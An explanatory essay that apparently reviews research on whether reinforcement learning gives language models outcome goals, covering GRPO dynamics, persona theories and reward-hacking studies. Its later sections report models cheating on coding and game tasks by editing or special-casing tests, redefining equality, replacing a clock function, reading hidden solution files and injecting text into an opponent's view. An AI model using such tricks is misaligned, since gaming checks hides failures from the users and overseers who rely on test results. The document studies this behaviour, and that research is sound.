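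Chance enters because the model can only learn from responses it happens to write. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, start from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. They then work out how often an update does take place but misses a particular rare, rewarded response. With $N$ responses per group, a total success rate of $\mu$ and a probability of $\tau$ for the rare response, this happens with probability

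$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

In the bug example, with groups of 16, the result is about 0.67, so about two-thirds of the early groups would reinforce real fixes without containing any edited tests. Plyusov and colleagues show that the probability of responses that would be rewarded but were not sampled can shrink while the overall success rate rises. In their simulation of a policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, medium-sized groups narrowed the range of correct actions most. Small groups often produced no update, and very large groups rarely missed correct actions.

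A rare strategy can also become common by chance if it succeeds early in training, in a group where no other attempt does. Training then makes the model use it more often, which gives it more chances to be rewarded. Two training runs with the same grader could therefore produce models that favor different strategies, so it is risky to infer a model's aim from how often it uses a particular one.

### Learning from its own successes

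The model in the bug example starts out able to do everything it ends up doing. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a case where this kind of reweighting still turned failure into reliable success. The task was to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples worked through a running product before giving the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. Predicting the answer directly is very hard to learn, whereas the running product is easy. After millions of examples of next-token training, small transformers had learned the running product, but their single most likely response was still a short answer, which was correct no more often than a guess.

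Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final number quickly raised accuracy to 100%, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Long responses became more common because they were right more often. Before reinforcement learning, a quarter of the model's sampled responses were long and almost always right, while the rest were short and right half the time, so 40% of the correct responses were long. A model retrained to match its own correct responses would therefore write long ones 40% of the time, and 57% of the time after another round.

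*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar change on a far larger scale. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, it checked its work and tried alternatives more often, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the answer's correctness and formatting, not on the reasoning itself. Longer working could have spread in the same way as in the multiplication task, though researchers dispute whether this kind of training also gives large models new abilities.

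A theory of planning as path-finding shows what a model can gain by practising on its own output. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on routes through a network of 100 points with one-way connections. Each training text named a start and a goal, then gave a valid route generated by a random walk. Training covered about a fifth of the reachable pairs of points, and the model had to find routes between the others.

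Wang and colleagues assumed, with support from their experiments, that the model chooses each next point using only the current point and the goal. They proved that training on example routes then teaches it to move from one point to another as often as the examples with that goal did. It does not learn that if A leads to B and B leads to C, A also leads to C. They also proved that when correct routes score 1, wrong ones score 0 and there is no penalty, the policy-gradient loss is identical to the loss for imitating the model's own correct routes. Reinforcement learning helps because the model tries new routes and learns from those that work. In the experiments, accuracy on new pairs fell steadily when training continued on the fixed examples, and rose with reinforcement learning.

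After the model had found a correct route for every training pair, further training without a penalty reduced the variety of its routes until it gave only one for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs then declined. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, any step that the model still takes has a probability proportional to $q_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{p/\lambda}$, where $q_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the step's original probability and $p$ is the chance that the step belongs to a successful route. This is Korbak's formula applied to single steps, with the chance of eventual success in place of the reward.

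The formula ties each step to its consequences, but the trained network doesn't have to simulate them. It can store which step works for each current point and goal, as an experienced commuter knows which exit to take without picturing the rest of the journey. The goal is also a token in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues' model became better at reaching a text target.

### Answers and actions

The reward for a mathematics problem depends only on the text of the response. R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. A response that passes once will pass every time, whatever is happening in the world. A model could therefore aim only at a text target, "write the correct number in the box", and do as well in training as one that aimed at getting the grader to record a pass. In programming competitions, a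 compiler runs the finished code on test cases, so the score depends on what the program does, but the model gets no test results until its response is over.

An agent with tools faces a different problem. It writes an action, receives an observation such as an error message, and writes another action. The probability of the whole episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. The environment's part does not depend on the network's weights, so it vanishes from the gradient:

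$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the episode, $a_t$ is an action and $h_t$ is everything that came before it. *SkillForge* (2026) applies GRPO to agents in this way: each episode scores 0 or 1, and only the tokens of the actions get trained, while observations serve as context. In pre-training, by contrast, the error message in a programmer's log is text to predict like any other.

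The same command can succeed in one environment and fail in another. For example, changing the comparison on line 40 earns a reward only if the fault is there. No fixed text works across thousands of different programs, and a learned habit that doesn't adapt to its surroundings will often fail. Training therefore favours models whose actions depend on what the files contain and what the last command did. Training on programming should also create more pressure toward outcome targets than training on mathematics does, because keeping track of whether the program works is useful at nearly every step.

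The pressure against imitation is weaker, since a model imitating an engineer would also respond to error messages. To measure how differently mathematics and tool use shape a model's targets, researchers would have to train one copy of the same model on each kind of task, then compare the copies on cases where the likely text and the useful action differ.

When ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model on several actions, an early action gets credit for rewards that come much later. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, compares this with a method that optimises one step at a time, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method scores each action on its immediate reward and on an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards that arrive later do not affect that score.

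Suppose an agent must first write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, vague tests make the second step easier to pass, so the reward for passing reinforces vague tests, even if nobody notices that they are vague. Under MONA, the agent gets credit for its tests only as far as the overseer thinks they will be useful, so it gets no extra credit just for making the second step easier. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an agent has no reason to learn opaque multi-step strategies, because they bring no extra reward or approval and probably take effort to carry out. The agent can still exploit a mistake in the score for a single step, which they consider an easier problem.

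An agent trained with MONA may prepare carefully for later steps because the overseer approved of preparation, even though later results never shaped its actions. An agent trained in the ordinary way may do the same because preparation led to higher reward later. Far-sighted behaviour in a finished model is therefore not enough to tell which kind of training produced it, but strategies that help later and that no overseer would have approved of suggest optimisation across steps.

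### Does the reward become the goal?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training will not usually produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He is disputing the assumption that a trained agent has reward as its goal, which is natural to make because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward. His claim covers policy gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO.

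Turner asks readers to replace the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In the policy gradient, the reward $r$ multiplies a change to the weights, and the model need not receive $r$ as an input. If a robot puts away rubbish and its trainer presses a reward button, the update strengthens whatever computation led the robot to act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button get stronger only if the robot was already having them and they contributed to the action.

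Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that care about reward, because selection acts equally on everything that goes along with reward in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. He also argues that an agent that already cares about tidying would avoid the button, because pressing it could change what the agent cares about and leave the rubbish where it is.

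Some mathematical results guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that these results require the agent to explore every option enough. A person who learned this way would end up taking any drug that was rewarding enough, even if it were on the other side of the world, but real learners can avoid ever trying it.

The argument is persuasive against the idea that reward must become the goal by definition. It is less persuasive against reward-seeking in language models, because their pre-training text already covers reinforcement learning, graders and reward. A model can therefore generate the thought "this is what the grader will check" early in reinforcement learning, which will strengthen the thought if it helps. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed how pre-training affects the argument, and he has since accepted that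 it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees with him more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner's argument allows for outcome targets. The robot in his example steers towards a state of the world in which the rubbish has been put away. If he is right, outcome-based training could still replace text targets with outcome targets, but these would more often be things that accompanied reward, such as working programs or passing tests, than the reward value itself.

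Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it. He accepts that today's language models do not look like this, and he attributes the difference to how they learned. He argues that models trained by imitation behave in roughly human ways because they copy people, while most reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its consequences, without favouring human scruples. He thinks current models' competence comes mostly from imitation and only slightly from reinforcement learning, but he expects the balance to shift if models have to keep learning in fields where there is nobody to imitate.

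The penalised formula makes the disagreement more precise. Its first factor, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, reflects what the model learned by imitation, and its second, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, reflects the consequences. With a strong penalty or brief training, the first factor still rules out most things that people would not write. Reward matters more as the penalty weakens and the reference model moves. Byrnes's conclusion also requires the rewarded behaviour to be ruthless, which depends on the grader and the model's other training. Developers who keep rewarding honest conduct would also be adding to the second factor.

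Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research offer a more general account, the *behavioral selection model*. According to this model, an AI will tend to have the motivations, or other patterns of thought, that lead it to behave in ways that get those patterns selected. The coding agent might pass tests in training because it aims to repair programs (if the tests are good), because it aims to get tests to pass, or because it aims to stay in use and expects developers to keep a model that passes. Reward strengthens all of these aims as long as they produce the same actions. It also strengthens a habit if the task varies so little that the habit keeps working.

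An agent that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to repair the code properly behave differently in training only when a test is faulty or incomplete. Each such case rewards the first agent and penalises the second, so the proportion of faulty tests could matter more than the total amount of reinforcement learning. Where no such cases arise, the reward does not favour either aim, and the outcome depends on the model's prior inclinations and on what is easiest for the network to learn. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once the model is in use. It also identifies reflection as an important omission, since a model may reconsider its own motivations and change them in ways that selection on past behaviour does not predict.

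## Could reasoning models still be imitating text?

A model starts outcome-based training with inclinations it learned from predicting text. A reasoning model might therefore still be imitating text, and this training might have changed only which character it portrays.

### Simulators and characters

AI safety researchers in the 2010s debated the merits of agents, which pursue a goal unprompted, genies, which carry out one order at a time, and oracles, which answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts how the writer Janus argued in September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, that language models are *simulators* rather than any of these. A simulator is a rule for continuing a sequence, and the characters that appear when it runs are separate from the rule. The laws of physics govern both a hunting fox and a falling rock, but they don't have the fox's goal. Similarly,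 a language model could write the words of someone with a goal without having that goal.

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to models after post-training. In their persona selection model, pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over characters who might be speaking as "the Assistant". Each post-training example then serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the character, training on a response $y$ to an input $x$ changes its probability roughly as Bayes' rule would:

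$$P(h\mid x,y)\propto P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Unlike the penalised optimum described earlier, which makes rewarded responses more likely, this formula makes a kind of character more likely. It therefore also predicts changes in behaviour that was not trained. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states.

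In the shop example, suppose the model gives 95% probability to a careful engineer who edits a failing test 1% of the time, and 5% to a corner-cutter who does so 30% of the time. If training rewards one edited test, and the model treats this as evidence about the character, the corner-cutter's probability rises from 5% to 61%. The chance of another edited test rises from about 2% to 19%, and other corner-cutting behavior also becomes more likely. If the user had asked the agent to edit the test, both characters would probably have complied, so the edit would be weak evidence of which one was speaking.

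In experiments, models trained to insert security flaws into code sometimes went on to produce text expressing a desire to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues also explain why training might keep using characters instead of building something new. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that learned Go without human games. But a pre-trained network can already model people pursuing all sorts of goals, and adapting this ability is probably easier than learning another way to pursue goals. Reasoning models still show signs of imitating people. OpenAI's o3, for example, has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A human programmer might well say this, but it is false of o3. Such remarks show that some imitation remains, but not that imitation controls the model's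 choice of actions.

Under the persona selection model, post-training can still teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant does. But Marks and colleagues expect their account to be more complete if post-training teaches little that is new. They consider the evidence on this mixed. Models in one study struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models in another seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

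### What the base model could already do

Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities concerns a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large $k$ measures how many it can solve given many attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92% on that problem.

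In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
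|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model about four times as likely to solve a training problem on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than before. This can happen when a model gets better at some problems and stops solving others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and after training it solves one on 90% of attempts and the other on none. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while its average chance of solving one within 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

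The problems each model solved support this reading. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

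Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's reasoning was under the base model. They used *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical responses. They concluded that this reasoning already existed in the base model.

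This perplexity test is weaker than it looks because it covered only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide one decisive step. In a 1,000-token response, a single token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, but it makes the whole response far less likely. An agent's choice to edit a test instead of repairing the program could be such a step.

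In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The Qwen model often solved problems by writing Python code without running it, and training made it do this more often. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model to aim for right answers. A large rise in test scores is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired an outcome target.

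Venhoff and colleagues (2025) went further in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, recovering much of a reasoning model's performance without training the base model. They adjusted the base model's internal activity at selected points in its reasoning to prompt steps such as checking or backtracking. This closed up to 91% of the gap with the reasoning model while changing only 12% of tokens. The reasoning model helped decide when to make these adjustments, so the base model had the skills but not the ability to choose when to use them. That ability could come from tracking whether the work is likely to succeed, or simply from having learned which phrases should trigger a check.

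### Longer training, new combinations and tools

Yue and colleagues trained for only 450 steps. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, periodically replacing the reference model. The trained model outperformed the starting model even when both had many attempts at each task, and it solved some tasks on which the starting model had always failed. It improved most where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment shows what long reinforcement learning can add to a reasoning model, not to a base model.

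Results from larger models are also inconclusive. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the base version solved about 9% more problems than the RLVR-trained version on one test when each had 128 attempts. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with training on worked examples and reports that RLVR's advantage was large in 7-billion-parameter models but much smaller at 32 billion. It interprets this as a sign that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models and mostly makes large ones more efficient. But the gap could also narrow because larger models learn more from examples, so this is indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

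*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some with no correct answer in 256 attempts became solvable. More problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gain. When the researchers trained only on cases where the model had been least successful, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

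*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) nevertheless argues that without exploration from outside, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. Whether this conflicts with the new solutions depends on what "contains" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model already contains anything it could produce after training. But if the base model would need a billion attempts to find a solution, it is more useful to describe the trained model's ability to find it as new.

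Reweighting can create such abilities by combining old ones. Suppose a problem needs two steps, each of which the base model takes one time in a thousand. It takes both about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail to solve the problem in 256 attempts. If training on other problems rewards each step separately until the model takes each half the time, it will solve the combined problem on about a quarter of its attempts.

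In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in a row. The model then solved problems with longer chains than any it had practised or been rewarded for. Training on correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this improvement. Reinforcement learning had taught the model a general way to combine operations.

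Yue and colleagues suggested that the limits they had found might not apply to agents, because an agent gets new information from its environment. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of paragraphs. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first look up the director's name and then use it in a second search. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot do this, however many attempts it gets, so Zhai and colleagues varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

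With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the starting model solved 77 of 100 questions of this kind and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. On mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, both models solved 84. The difference on the search questions is small. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven among the six questions where the models differed would occur about 22% of the time. The starting model could also be able to solve some of the questions it missed, since 64 attempts will probably all fail on a question that it solves 0.5% of the time or less.

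The contrast with imitation is clearer. A third model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, solved 73 of the 100. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this one missed, and missed one that it solved. Even so, Zhai and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as reweighting strategies the starting model already had. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used what it retrieved, and what it searched for changed little.

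The early finding therefore holds for short training runs on mathematics, including some with fairly large models, but it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat them on systems such as Claude because their developers do not release the base models.

### Abilities and aims

Even a complete account of a model's abilities would not show what it plans for. An agent that could always edit tests, and now does so whenever a repair looks difficult, has gained no ability. But if it chooses between editing and repairing according to which will produce a recorded pass, its aim has changed. This could be true even if every one of its actions also appears in the base model's output, because the change is in how the agent chooses among them.

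A model can also gain new abilities while keeping the aim of writing likely text. Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, which trains a small model to predict a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the small model's performance even at large $k$. These gains came from text prediction, the kind of training that gives the least reason to expect an outcome target.

Under a proposal that Marks and colleagues call the *router*, an aim could arise from choosing among characters. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that the user enjoys talking to. Each character would behave as it does in the training text, and none would need to care about engagement, yet the system would pursue it. A coding agent could switch from a careful engineer to one who cuts corners when the tests keep failing.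 Someone who studied either character alone would miss that the system was aiming to pass the tests.

Marks and colleagues contrast the router with the *shoggoth* view, in which the network has its own goals and merely acts out the Assistant. They regard the router as much less sophisticated than a shoggoth and expect its "goal" to be predictable from training. They are unsure which view is right, or how heavier reinforcement learning will change the answer. They have the impression that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report no measurements of this.

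### What would count against imitation?

The imitation view is hard to refute because a faithful imitator of a planner will do what the planner does. A reader commenting on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that its supporters could have explained the insecure-code result whichever way it came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed harmless would also have looked like good character prediction. A co-author replied that the training examples were too blatant to pass for ordinary carelessness, and that the test is whether malice increases compared with the original model. The reader admitted that the bird-name result was harder to explain both ways, but asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

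Some evidence counts against the strict view that a post-trained network only predicts text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether the model's task will be a probability puzzle (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When the model had to continue the user's message with the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the post-trained model generally favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

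An ordinary author has no reason to expect a fair coin to land on the more agreeable side. Defenders of the imitation view can reply that the Assistant's traits have carried over into the network's portrayal of the user. The result also can't show what outcome-based training does, because Claude's post-training includes other methods and the model was choosing a word in a story, not affecting a real coin.

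Reasoning models could also fall between imitation and a new kind of agent. Commenters on the essay discussed a forecast in which heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant instead of replacing it. One of the essay's authors compared this to mammals' forelimbs, which share an ancestral structure but now differ greatly from it and from one another. The network might keep using machinery it developed for imitating people while gradually coming to behave like nobody in the training text. Evidence that it reuses this machinery would then not show that it is still predicting what a person would write.

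*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems and argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. A simple reasoning model might propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and then choose the best. Its character can affect both which answers it proposes and which it chooses. The essay predicts that reinforcement learning will make both steps more efficient, until the process resembles the search of a game-playing program. The training text contains no real superintelligence to copy, so the network would have to extrapolate from the characters it has learned. A commenter replied that whatever motivations training had been reinforcing would mostly persist. Neither the essay nor the reply includes an experiment, but the essay identifies a limit to the imitation view, since "what the character would write" no longer gives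 a clear prediction once a model does things that no person can do.

For current models, the two views still differ on behaviour that no human text would make likely. Researchers could describe a brilliant and stubborn engineer to a base model, then measure the probability it assigns to the reasoning model's decisive actions. An action would be much harder to explain as imitation if the base model assigned it a very low probability under every such description, and if it changed with the environment so as to keep succeeding. Strange behaviour alone would not be enough, since Marks and colleagues attribute errors such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to a network portraying its character badly. However, a bad portrayal should rarely produce working programs.

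Another test is whether a model keeps working after its task is cancelled. A model that struggles with a bug for a long time could be imitating a persistent engineer, but even a stubborn engineer usually stops when the customer cancels the job. An agent that understood the cancellation and still looked for ways to get a pass recorded would be pursuing that result rather than imitating an engineer.

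The views also differ when the grader rewards something that conflicts with the character's stated values. Suppose an agent says it would never edit a test. Researchers could keep its instructions and the task wording the same and change only what it believes the grader will reward, as in experiments discussed later. If it edits tests only when it expects a reward for doing so, its stated values do not explain its behaviour. A defender of imitation could say that the network is portraying a hypocrite. But hypocrites in the training text also deceive people when nobody is grading them, so the model should become less honest elsewhere too. Explicit permission to edit tests during training should prevent much of this spread, as it did with insecure code. If the model followed the grader closely but was scrupulous everywhere else, with or without such permission, hypocrisy would be a poor explanation.

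## What do reward hacking and test tampering show?

A diligent programmer who cannot get a program to pass a test does not rewrite the test to accept the fault. Editing the test is therefore unlikely behavior for such a programmer, but it is an effective way to get a recorded pass. Cheating separates these two targets, imitating the programmer and getting the pass, in a way that ordinary successful work can't because it meets both. Researchers have measured this kind of cheating in many models.

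A model that cheats departs from what a diligent engineer would write, but it may not be planning for the grader's verdict. It may be repeating a fixed trick that training rewarded. It may be copying people, since the internet has many examples of students cheating and programmers deleting awkward tests. Its instructions may be ambiguous, since a user who asks for every test to pass has not clearly ruled out changing the tests. Or it may misunderstand the task and change a sound test as a result.

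These explanations lead to different predictions. A fixed trick should persist when it stops working, and cheating that comes from ambiguity should disappear when someone states the rules. Incompetent cheating should be about as common when it doesn't help as when it does. Copied cheating is the hardest to rule out, because doing so requires an independent estimate of the likely text, as any other test of imitation does.

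### Cheating under clear instructions

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its tasks. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research problems, according to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions that one of the cheats was to replace the clock function to trick the scoring program.

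METR also tried rewording a task's instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The rate of cheating was 80% both with the original wording and when the prompt included "Please do not cheat". It was 70% when the prompt forbade reward hacking by name, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per prompt, in which case the difference between 80% and 95% could easily be chance. But ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for cheating that continues despite a request not to cheat, and tampering with a clock is deliberate. The experiment does not rule out that the model used a fixed trick or copied one.

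Zhong and colleagues made cheating easier to identify by giving models tasks that they could not pass honestly. They took 349 repairs to real software projects and 103 short programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In the *one-off* version, they changed the expected result of a single test, as if the shop's test wrongly required free delivery at £45. In the *conflicting* version, they kept the correct test and added another that required a different result, as if one test required free delivery on a £50 order and the other a £4 charge on the same order. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flaw. For the software repairs, they also checked that the genuine fix failed the altered tests. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken the specification or changed a test.

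GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting repairs, and o3 passed 49%. An agent might pass a one-off repair through an innocent mistake, by taking the odd test as a correction to the specification. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation for most of the conflicting passes, because no ordinary function can return two different answers for the same input.

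The instructions still made a large difference on the conflicting short problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. GPT-5 almost always stopped forcing a pass when the prompt made clear that nobody wanted one, much as a goal-directed rat stops working for food that has lost its value. The comparison is loose because the strictest prompt also forbade the action itself. On the software repairs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

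The agents may have cheated partly because they had no good way to stop. The prompt told them to stop if a test was flawed, but the program running the experiment reported each failure and sent them back to work. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent trying to get a pass recorded would gain nothing by flagging the task, unless it expected credit for doing so. Much of GPT-5's cheating therefore seems to depend on pressure to submit something.

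### Fixed tricks and changing methods

How the agents cheated is better evidence about whether they relied on fixed tricks than how often they cheated. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats on the conflicting repairs into four kinds: editing the tests, recognising a test and treating it differently, counting calls to a function so that it could return different answers, and redefining when two values count as equal. GPT-5 and o3 used each kind in more than 14% of their cheats. One task required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a new type of value that counted as equal to any string. An engineer would hardly ever write this as a repair, and it makes sense only as a response to that contradiction.

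Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it relied on one method and did not look hard for another. But the researchers enforced the read-only rule by restoring the original tests at scoring, so an agent that thought its edit had worked would have had no reason to try anything else.

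The models' use of varied methods rules out a single memorised trick, but they could still have learned a broader habit of doing whatever makes a test pass. The broader that habit is, the less it differs from having a passing test as a goal. The remaining difference is whether the behaviour stops when passing no longer matters, which these studies tested only through changes in wording.

Roth and colleagues instead varied how hard it was to succeed without cheating. They gave models text-based games and a set of files in which they had planted opportunities to cheat. In single-player games, a model could read a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded each use of these opportunities, so the researchers did not need a person or another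 model to judge what had happened.

In three puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzle became harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle. The opportunity to cheat stayed the same, so a habit of cheating at every opportunity does not explain the rise, though a habit of cheating after failing could. Roth and colleagues ran each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty only ten times, so the trend is more reliable than the cheating rate for any one combination.

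ImpossibleBench appears to contradict this, because models there cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. But the altered tests made every task impossible to pass honestly, so a harder task only made cheating harder, since an agent had to understand more of the software to find a shortcut. Roth and colleagues likewise found less cheating when they hid the solution more deeply. Both results fit an agent that takes the easier route to success, but an agent that finds chances to cheat only by accident would also miss the well-hidden ones.

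A similar pattern appears in science problems, where models cheat by getting the right answer without the intended reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size and tried nearby ones until a set matched. Such shortcuts accounted for 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. When the researchers discouraged shortcuts and let models abstain, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

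These models produced answers that a grader would accept, whether or not they could derive them. This is weak evidence of an outcome target, because writing the correct number is also a text target. People also guess in exams, and a question that asks only for an answer doesn't clearly forbid guessing. Ren and colleagues' design therefore doesn't rule out copying, ambiguity, or a learned habit of guessing first and checking afterwards.

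### Does repeating a hack show intent?

Roth and colleagues argue that repeated cheating is unlikely to be accidental. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, and ran each model through the series 20 times. Models often needed several games to find the hidden solution file, but once they had read it, they almost always cheated again.

Accident or curiosity might explain why an agent opens an unknown file once, but not why it opens the file again in every later game. However, a fixed trick would produce the same repetition. Text prediction could too, since a transcript in which a player has looked up the answer three times is likely to continue with a fourth.

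Comparing models that have just cheated with models in general is also misleading. If one model cheats in every game and another never does, the overall rate is 50% and the rate after a previous cheat is 100%, even though cheating has changed neither model. A model that has found the file also doesn't need to search for it again. Moving the file halfway through the run would be a more informative test. An agent with a fixed trick would keep opening the old location, while an agent pursuing the solution would look for the new one.

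The full benchmark of 12 models and 21 games also gives little sign of a general drive to win by any means. On average, models cheated in 17.2% of three-game runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rates varied greatly with the kind of opportunity. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to change what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. Some opportunities were easier to find than others, so part of this variation may reflect skill.

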